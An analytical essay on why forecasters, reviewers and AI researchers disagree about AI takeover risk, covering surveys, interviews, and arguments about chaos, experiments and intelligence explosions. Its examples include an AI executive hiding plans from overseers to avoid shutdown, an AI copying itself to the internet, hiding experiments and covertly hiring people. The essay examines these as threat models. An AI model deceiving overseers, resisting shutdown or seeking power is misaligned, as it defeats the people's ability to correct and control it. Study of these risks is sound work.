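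When asked more directly, the superforecasters gave a median 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will lead to human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying this by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives about 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's whole argument. The later deadline probably explains some of the difference, and the absence of a chain of premises may explain some too. Even so, 6% is low given that the question assumes AGI will exist. It covers both the chance that AGI turns against humans and the chance that it wins, so it doesn't isolate the overpowering step.

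### Do other low estimators doubt the same premise?

Open Philanthropy also collected reviews from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, most of whom gave probabilities for the same premises. Twelve of these reviews are public. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, at least 77%, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Four reviewers gave low estimates (about 1% or less), and four gave high ones (about 10% or more).

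| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | No figure | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Soares | 90% | 95% | Over 77% |

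Every low estimator gave disempowerment 30% or less, and every high estimator gave it 50% or more. But the two groups also don't overlap on alignment difficulty, which every low estimator put at 40% or less and every high estimator at 65% or more. They do overlap on each of the other four premises.

Including the reviewers in between doesn't single out one premise either. Among the eleven who gave figures for both premises, each premise has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the overall estimate, where 1 would mean that ranking the reviewers by the premise and by their totals gives exactly the same order. Some correlation is inevitable because the premises are factors in the total. With eleven people, small differences between the premises' correlations aren't meaningful.

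The main doubt varies among the low estimators. Lifland is a convenient high estimator to compare them with, because Lifland's six answers multiply to the stated total of 30%. If we measure the gap by how many times the higher estimate must be halved to reach the lower one, alignment difficulty accounts for 37% of the gap between Lifland and Garfinkel, and disempowerment for 23%. For Thorstad, the shares are 47% and 36%. Disempowerment is the larger of the two only for Aschenbrenner, at 34% against 16%.

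Their written arguments fit these numbers. Garfinkel named the difficulty of alignment as the most important point of disagreement with Carlsmith. Garfinkel's comparison was that planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making pants produces pants that explode. Garfinkel thought it was still an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a crashing plane or exploding pants. Thorstad's published criticism also concerns an early part of the argument. *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical results that others have used to argue that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power. That is a doubt about whether AI would be hostile, although Thorstad was also skeptical of permanent disempowerment.

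The anonymous computer scientist comes closest to doubting only that AI could overpower humanity. This reviewer was nearly certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070 and gave high-impact failures a probability of more than 80%, but put disempowerment far below 1%.

Other reviewers reached fairly low totals even though they expected AI to win any serious contest. The philosopher David Wallace put disempowerment at 75% but his overall estimate was only 2%, mostly because he gave APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. An anonymous software engineer put disempowerment at 90% and also reached 2% overall, because he or she gave high-impact failures a 10% chance. In September 2022 the superforecasters' answers on disempowerment also ranged widely, from 0% to 70%, and one who answered 50% had an overall estimate of just 0.04%.

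Doubt about disempowerment is the biggest source of the gap between Carlsmith and the typical superforecaster, but not all low estimators share it. Among the reviewers, doubt that AI will be hard to align matters about as much. The superforecasters are unusual because they think disempowerment is very unlikely but worry more than Carlsmith does about alignment.

### Does a long chain push estimates down?

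Soares objected to the method of multiplying the probabilities of several premises. He argued that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100% and give each premise something like 50%. Multiplying *n* premises then gives about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three premises and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of premises. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy.

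Soares's remedy is to become much more confident as the chain goes on. If the early premises come true, whoever listed them in advance probably understood something about how the world works, so the later ones deserve more trust. Soares's own estimates show how hard this is. For a three-premise version of the argument, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares's quick answers to the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to only 69%.

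Soares also complained that the argument makes catastrophe depend on many things going wrong, so that survival becomes the default. One could equally make survival depend on several things going right. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival.

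Lifland made the related criticism that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether some particular AI system will defeat humanity. Lifland thought they should instead ask how the world could reach a state in which no developer will ever release such a system, even as the number of developers grows. That state may be hard to reach, so very high probabilities of failure could be justified even though they feel overconfident.

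Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to be true. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny, and describing it in fewer steps wouldn't make it larger. The skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides, and to identify any hidden cause that would make several premises true together. Carlsmith thought that almost any story of AI taking power includes a trillion dollars of damage and then full disempowerment, so these premises rule out few routes to catastrophe. Humanity might also survive without meeting all three conditions for survival. In reply to Lifland, Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need for a lasting safe state, but thought that a broad focus on "winning" would bring in too many other problems, such as human misuse of AI.

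Carlsmith's answer was still about 5% when he shortened the argument to three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he already knew the earlier result and had tried to keep the numbers consistent. Some of the superforecasters' answers support Soares. Most gave an overall probability close to the product of their six probabilities for the premises, but one whose answers multiply to 0.4% put it at 15%, and another whose answers multiply to 0.007% put it at 5%. For these two, multiplying the premises gave a much lower number than judging the conclusion directly.

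However, false modesty about each premise can't explain the superforecasters' 5% on disempowerment, because habitual caution pulls probabilities toward 50%, and 5% is a confident answer. A failure of imagination could explain it better. Forecasters who find a trillion-dollar AI disaster far-fetched may have trouble picturing the world after one, and may keep judging AI's chances by how easily people can control it today. In replying to Soares, Carlsmith gave a similar reason for considering a revision to the disempowerment figure. The worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be largely the same ones in which it goes on to take over.

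## What do AI researchers say in interviews and surveys?

The superforecasters and most of Carlsmith's reviewers assigned a probability to each step of an argument, but few people who build AI systems have done so. The evidence about their views comes mostly from interviews and questionnaires, which show what objections they raise but seldom how much each objection affects their estimate of the risk.

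### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke with 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 were picked at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five came from outside recommendations. Their median age was about 30, and PhD students were the largest group. In a talk that June, Gates (2022) said the invitations did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting mainly people already interested in those risks. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates often argued back.

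Gates asked each researcher when, if ever, AI would be general enough to do a job such as running a company, and then presented two arguments that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous. The first was that they won't optimize exactly what their designers intended. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, and pointed out how hard it is to express such wishes in mathematics. The second was that these systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. In the example for this argument, the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, so it writes a memo that leaves out whatever might get it stopped.

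Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that such general AI would arrive. Fifty-five accepted the argument about designers' intentions at some point, and the same number accepted the one about shutdown. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about intentions, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it.

Both arguments are mainly about whether AI would act against people's wishes, the second step of the four-step chain. Only the words "and this is dangerous" relate to the third step, whether it would succeed. When Gates put the shutdown argument to the audience at the talk, one reply was "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger". That view is hard to count as either accepting or rejecting the argument, but it matters most here. Gates did argue in the talk that AI could be powerful, saying it could copy itself, earn money online, buy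 computing power and design a pandemic. None of the core interview questions covered AI's power, so researchers who doubted it had to bring it up themselves.

The two most common objections to the shutdown argument were that developers wouldn't give an AI an objective that made it resist shutdown, and that humans or other AI systems would oversee it. The first is a doubt about motive. The second includes the balance doubt, but the analysis counted "human oversight" and "AI checks and balances" under a single label, so the totals don't show how common the balance doubt was on its own.

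Fewer researchers said that people could simply switch the AI off or physically stop it. Gates replied that an AI as good at reasoning as a human might foresee the attempt and copy itself to the internet. Some researchers suggested not telling the AI that it could be shut down, but Gates expected it to work that out. Others thought people would see the danger coming and halt development, which Gates doubted because of the money and power behind the technology.

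Researchers mentioned AI's lack of a body mainly as a reason why general AI wouldn't arrive. Some thought it would need robotics, perhaps even robots raised like human children. This objection concerns the first step, so it is separate from the bottleneck doubt, though the two sound similar. A system with no body that outperformed people at nearly all cognitive work would refute this objection but leave the bottleneck doubt unaffected. Four of the eight robotics researchers in the sample rejected the shutdown argument, the highest share of any field, though only three rejected the argument about intentions. People who work with robots may well find it hard to imagine machines defending themselves, but eight people are too few to establish that.

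Doubt that AI could overpower humanity may also explain another common reply. Some researchers said that humans have alignment problems too, since people often want different things from one another, so the danger from AI is no worse than what society already handles. This argument is reassuring only if an AI has about as much power as a person. Gates answered that a very advanced AI would be far more powerful than most people, since few people ever lead a country.

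These answers were often first reactions. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Of the 30 who said at some point that general AI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which released the first 11 conversations, Gates noted that the five recommended researchers had thought about alignment an unusual amount, and that the wider sample's arguments were generally less carefully worked out. The totals are also rough, because one person did most of the labeling, nobody checked all of it, and Gates didn't ask everyone every question.

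### Optimists who knew the arguments

Unfamiliarity can't explain the optimism of the people interviewed by the research group AI Impacts. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) describes conversations with five researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be developed safely: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Christiano, Shah and Gleave worked on AI safety.

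Christiano, Shah, Gleave and Hanson all found the traditional arguments for AI risk relatively unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in AI ability fairly unlikely. They also expected that the problem would become easier to solve once people knew more about powerful systems, and that ordinary machine learning researchers would try to fix it as the evidence grew.

All four were optimistic partly because they expected AI to improve gradually, so that its early failures would be small and engineers could learn from them before the stakes became high. Most of this optimism concerns whether people will build AI that turns against them, rather than who would win if they did.

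The economist Hanson bases his doubt mainly on competition among many systems. Since a long public debate in 2008, he has argued that innovation comes in many small pieces spread across many firms, so one project is unlikely to leave all the others far behind. This is the main assumption behind the balance doubt, and Hanson states it openly. But gradual progress doesn't guarantee many comparable systems, since a single company could slowly pull ahead.

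These "optimistic" researchers also didn't necessarily give very low estimates. Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. If "not safe" meant a catastrophe, the remaining 10% would count as a high estimate here. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Shah's reasons were again mostly about the second step. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, but he saw no "particularly compelling argument" that it does.

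### Nine statements about AI

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure how common such objections are. Field transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and reworded the top nine as statements. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, which is narrower than superhuman AI.

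Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 respondents, 87 reached the final third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship that Field also attended. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the statements. The other two were about whether AIs might deserve moral concern and whether safety work wastes time.

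| Statement (shortened) | Everyone: share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
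| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differed by only 0.36 points on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn AIs off. This suggests that they disagree more about whether humans could stop a badly behaved AI than about whether it would develop a drive for self-preservation. Academics were also slightly doubtful that people can always turn AIs off, with an average of 2.93, just below the neutral point.

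The safety researchers' averages almost certainly come from only seven people, because all nine averages are multiples of one seventh. With seven people, an average of 1.29 for the off-switch statement means that the ratings added up to 9. None of the seven can have agreed with the statement, since a single 4 and six ratings of 1 would add up to 10. The views of seven people, mostly from the same fellowship, aren't a good estimate of what safety researchers think in general.

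The off-switch statement is also ambiguous. Someone may agree because an AI would have no reason to resist, or because it would resist and fail. Someone else may disagree because society will have come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, even if it isn't hostile. The statement bears more directly than any other on whether AI could overpower humanity, but answers to it also depend on views about AI's motives and human behavior.

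### Two clusters, or one scale?

Field concluded that experts fall into two camps. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will lack their own goals, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The evidence for these camps is a network diagram of the most strongly correlated statements, with a line between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant at the 5% level. With 111 respondents, a correlation that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred, but it is still weak. At the threshold, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared), so many people must hold one without the other.

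The diagram groups beliefs, and people may not be divided in the same way. It would show the same two clusters even if researchers were spread evenly along a scale from relaxed to worried, with most somewhere in the middle, because relaxed beliefs would still correlate with one another, as would worried ones. Some of Field's respondents certainly held views from both clusters. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. People who call the risks overstated therefore don't all give low estimates of catastrophe, and respondents weren't asked for a probability in any of the nine statements.

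In the appendix, people who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI built rated it 1.8. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated strongly with other beliefs, but the belief that some AIs may deserve moral concern had little correlation with the rest. Someone can think AIs may deserve moral concern without being especially worried or relaxed about controlling them.

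Field also tested how well respondents knew technical terms from AI safety. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. About 25 people knew the term well, so 15% is around four people. If all seven safety researchers were in this group and none of them agreed, the rate for the rest would be about 4 in 18, or 22%, which is still well below 41%.

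Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. But people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so their views may explain their familiarity. Field's experiment provides little support for the unfamiliarity explanation. Participants rated the statements again after reading either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a short news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, and the passages had no clear effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study hardly changed their estimates after a median of 80 hours.

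The survey's main weakness on the question of AI's power is that none of its nine statements says that a hostile AI would lack robots, factories or time, that other AIs would stop it, or that intelligence beyond the human level brings little extra power. Gates's interviews concentrated on what AI would want, so objections drawn from them were bound to do the same. Even so, the statements omit oversight by other AIs, which had been part of one of the two leading objections to the shutdown argument.

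Field published ten written answers about the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. They cover AI's goals, the weakness of current methods, misuse by corporations and gradual harm to society. One respondent called the idea that AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly" the top misconception. None mentioned physical bottlenecks or rival AIs. But Field selected these answers, and people asked about misconceptions won't necessarily give their own reasons for a low estimate, so we can't tell from the survey whether the bottleneck and balance doubts are rare among AI researchers.

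### What larger surveys ask

Larger surveys don't isolate the question of whether AI could overpower humanity either. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 respondents, one group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

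The question about control covers all four steps of the chain. No large survey of AI researchers seems to have asked them to assume that a hostile superhuman AI exists and estimate the chance that it would overpower humanity.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that, on the whole, they are not. Unlike Field's list, the open question doesn't push people toward a few prepared objections, but it only measures which worry comes first. A researcher who names disinformation may still put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, while one who names takeover may put it at 1%. Similarly, 17 people in Gates's interviews said they worried more about misuse than about misaligned AI, which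 ranks the dangers but doesn't show whether a misaligned AI could win.

### Low estimators in public

Public figures have given fuller reasons for doubting the danger, though they rarely separate the steps. Field reports that Yann LeCun believes the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero. When the BBC asked LeCun in June 2023 whether AI would take over the world, he answered, "No, this is a projection of human nature on machines." His doubt is about motive, since he thinks people want to dominate one another because of how humans evolved, and that a machine needn't share that desire just because it is intelligent.

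LeCun has also used the balance doubt, as in the argument about personal AI assistants. He argues that AI won't want power, and that if some AI does, other systems will protect people from it. Having both arguments makes an estimate near zero easier to defend, but it is hard to tell how much LeCun's estimate would rise if he gave up one of them. If someone persuaded him that rival AIs might cooperate against humans, he could still argue that they won't want power.

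The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan comes closer to the bottleneck doubt. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that the external world limits how fast AI can progress. On this view, better software alone isn't enough, because a system also has to learn from events outside the computer, which take time.

Narayanan says it "would be very much a point against the speed limit thesis" if AI could carry over what it learns in games to much more open-ended tasks, or if simulations became realistic enough to replace experience of the world. Other people can use these developments to test Narayanan's view, while LeCun's remark about human nature doesn't give them a way to test his.

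Narayanan gives no estimate of the risk of catastrophe in the conversation, so it doesn't show that the speed limit is a crux for his view of that risk. He is wary of forecasts that depend on narrow yes-or-no questions, and would rather compare whole worldviews by following many indicators over time. A limit on how fast AI improves would also be only part of the bottleneck doubt. It would give people longer to prepare for superhuman AI, but a system that was already superhuman might need much less new experience to plan an attack than it had needed to reach that level.

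## Does more intelligence keep bringing more power?

Some writers argue that extra intelligence would bring AI too little extra power to overpower humanity. They make three claims. The first is that some things are impossible to predict or compute, however intelligent the solver. The second is that knowledge requires experiments as well as thought. The third is that power over people comes more from resources, trust and position than from intelligence. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

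### What nobody can predict

The claim about prediction has mathematical support. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) asked what a mind with unlimited computing power could do if it had to obey the laws of physics. They focused on chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially.

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of such a system is off by a small amount e, and the error doubles every d days. After t days it has grown to e × 2^(t/d). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some larger size E, it lasts for T days:

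T = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

Because e is inside the logarithm, a measurement k times more precise extends the forecast by d × log₂(k) days, however good the forecast already was. With a doubling time d of three days, a thousandfold improvement adds 3 × log₂(1,000), or about 30 days, and adding another 30 requires a further thousandfold improvement. Better reasoning can't replace the more precise measurement, because the existing data don't contain the missing information.

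*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay from the same investigation, works through a simplified game in which a ball bounces between three round disks. The disks have a radius R of 2 cm and stand L = 5 cm apart. Each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's path by at least 2L ÷ R, which is 5. Even if the first error is the size of an atom, 12 bounces make it larger than the radius of a disk:

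5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

By the same arithmetic, a player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict three or four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more bounces, and quantum physics prevents anyone from doing much better.

For real weather, the formula is too generous. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in large weather systems double about every three days, but errors in the clouds inside them double faster, and errors in small eddies faster still. A finer model captures smaller features, and their errors grow more quickly. In Palmer's illustration, a model gives good forecasts for 7 days, halving the size of its grid boxes adds 3.5 days, halving them again adds 1.75, and so on forever:

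7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes a similar limit. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances spread and, after about two weeks, affect even the largest weather patterns.

Machine learning has raised some doubt about this limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions for an AI weather model called GraphCast until its forecasts for 2020 fitted the actual weather. The adjusted forecasts showed some skill for 33 days. But the method needs data on the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The adjustments cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86%, but in a different model the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four, so much of the gain probably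 came from canceling GraphCast's own errors.

Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems. The best stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so over 24 of them an error grows by a factor of about 26 billion. The methods must therefore have started with extremely precise data. AI can get close to the limit that chaos sets on prediction when the data are that precise, but data from outside mathematics seldom are.

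People may be partly chaotic too. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), experiments have found chaos in single neurons, small networks and sense organs, though the evidence for the whole brain is ambiguous. Where it occurs, prediction errors typically multiply in less than a second, so an AI couldn't simulate someone's brain and try out a thousand sentences to find the one that makes them obey. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) also dismisses stories in which an AI's odd remark to its guard sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI owning secret factories.

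### Winning without foresight

These results are good evidence that an AI couldn't plan every step of a takeover in advance. But humans can't predict chaotic systems either, and as one reader of the pinball essay wrote, "the AI doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans." The better army usually wins even when neither side can predict next month's weather.

It's also possible to control a system without predicting it far ahead. The pinball essay says that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. Gwern, a writer quoted in the discussion below the essay, says they can go for days without losing a ball. Another comment gives the example of fusion reactors, where very fast but not very smart control systems contain chaotic plasma by correcting each small deviation before it has time to grow. In the discussion of *Superintelligence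 Is Not Omniscience*, a reader similarly argued that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would make plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

AI Impacts points out that control is also limited, because corrections have to arrive faster than errors grow and reach the places where the errors start. For a human brain, that would mean more than one input a second, some at microscopic points inside the skull. Complete control of a person is therefore out of reach, but people can swindle or rule others without it. The need to keep watching and intervening is a larger problem for a hostile AI, because it would need access to the world throughout the takeover.

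How much the ceilings matter depends on the task. AI Impacts compares three games. Humans already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and machines have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. A takeover would probably involve more than one kind of task. Finding flaws in software is more like chess, while guessing how a dozen governments will react to a crisis in three months is more like pinball. AI Impacts takes the chaos argument seriously but still doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

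### What thinking alone can't discover

The claim about experiments doesn't depend on chaos. Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, develop it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar rounds of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round happened on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new scientific and social knowledge to require experiments on people and organizations, such as drug trials and tests of economic policies, and they don't expect societies to let anyone speed these up very much. A lot of useful knowledge also exists only as unwritten habits inside organizations.

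AI has improved fastest in software and mathematics because ideas in these fields can be tested without physical experiments. A computer can test software at once and at almost no cost, and checking a proof requires no laboratory. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. At one doubling every six months, it would grow from one hour to 16 hours in two years. An AI could become far better than any human at both software and mathematics without showing that it can discover new biology by thought alone.

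But success in those fields can still bring power. Breaking into computers is a software task, and someone who does it well can get money, secrets and more computers. People have also published the results of a huge number of experiments, which an AI can use without repeating the work. Readers of the pinball essay argued about what this means for biological weapons. One agreed with the team in the 2022 tournament that an AI would need many laboratory experiments. Another replied that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, though testing and manufacturing it may take a year or more. Both could be right, because the vaccine's designers built on decades of earlier experiments, while a virus that kills everyone would need features that nobody has tested.

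The social limits on experiments also protect less against a hostile AI than against a careless company. Regulators can refuse to approve a risky trial, but an AI trying to overpower humanity wouldn't seek their approval. It would have to hide its experiments, which might slow it down just as much.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology have given them the power to change the planet's climate. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want people to stop those capabilities from turning into power, for example by giving each system access only to what it needs, auditing it, and building in circuit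 breakers.

Power among humans doesn't track intelligence very closely. In an argument described by AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive ability, on average, than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence helps less in jobs with long time horizons, where good rules of thumb matter more than detailed prediction. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may just need other qualities as well, such as charisma, and so be less exceptional in any one of them. The data also cover only people within the normal human range, so they don't show what would happen if a chief executive could think a hundred times faster or work in a million places at once.

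One commenter on the pinball essay compared the question to Go, in which even an infinitely intelligent player will lose to an average human who starts with enough extra stones. The comparison fits the limits doubt well, because humanity starts with nearly all the land, money, armies and power stations. Another commenter replied that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can.

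The comparison between modern and ancient humans also weakens the doubt. If people with the same brains can differ so much in power, then human power is far from any natural limit, and an AI might go far beyond it by acquiring better tools. Whether it could acquire them depends mostly on access and physical bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also has a large gap as an argument about whether AI could overpower humanity, because they explicitly leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate and deeper analysis.

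They do make two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human experts are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks because of unavoidable randomness.

Even if they are right about forecasting, a small advantage in accuracy can bring large gains when someone uses it many times. Suppose an AI knows that certain events have a 60% chance of happening while everyone else believes 50%. If it can bet on a long series of these events at even odds, staking a fifth of its money each time, its money will typically double about every 34 bets. This growth would end once other people noticed and the odds changed. Still, a low limit on accuracy doesn't imply an equally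 low limit on what an accurate forecaster can gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor rightly criticize persuasion tests in which people have little to lose. In one study they discuss, people had nothing to lose in some tests and, in others, only a £20 bonus that would go to charity. Giving up £20 for a good cause is very different from helping an AI seize power. But an AI may not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. It could hire people and pay them well without telling them what the work was for.

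### Does intelligence run away with itself?

Some high estimators expect AI to keep designing better AI until it is vastly more intelligent than any human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives several reasons to doubt that such growth would last. One is that good ideas get harder to find. For example, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Growth also runs into bottlenecks. If software can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit, but not the last tenth, the whole process gets at most 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times faster. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

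Steady gains in skill can still decide a contest. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means about 100 to 1. A machine whose rating rises in a straight line therefore improves its odds against any given human exponentially. How fast returns to intelligence diminish depends on how they are measured, and the odds of winning are the natural measure for a struggle between AI and humans. But wars have no rating system, and nobody knows how steeply the odds would change with intelligence.

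Tadepalli models the feedback between AI and AI research more exactly, holding the number of computers and human researchers fixed. AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, how much research it produces from a given amount of computing power. Better efficiency alone eventually isn't enough, because the tasks that only humans can do hold everything up. Better capability alone spreads the same computers more and more thinly across the tasks. For each, Tadepalli calculates a rate of return, which is roughly how many times the improvement doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if the smaller of the two returns is greater than 1:

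min(efficiency returns, capability returns) > 1

Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so the condition is barely met. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, and runaway progress occurred in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training new systems and running experiments, so this result isn't quite a forecast. But it makes Thorstad's confidence that the singularity hypothesis is false look too strong, at least for a period of accelerating progress.

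Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that the most extreme kind of growth, in which AI capability reaches infinity on a particular date, is harder to get than recent models suggest. Whether it happens depends on the generation time, which is the time one AI takes to produce the next. If that is always six months, there can be only ten generations in five years, however large each improvement is. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into one year. Real generation times can't shrink to nothing, so Ord expects any such burst to end, though growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

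Neither result gives much support to a low estimate of catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, but he grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to such critics, argues that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. If AI needs only a modest advantage in intelligence to overpower humanity, the danger would remain even if its intelligence levelled off soon after passing the human range.

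### Three hundred million experts

AI may not need to be smarter than humans to overpower them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through their numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

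Karnofsky takes figures from a report on how much computing power such a system might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to work at human speed:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run 300 million copies for a year. This is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader.

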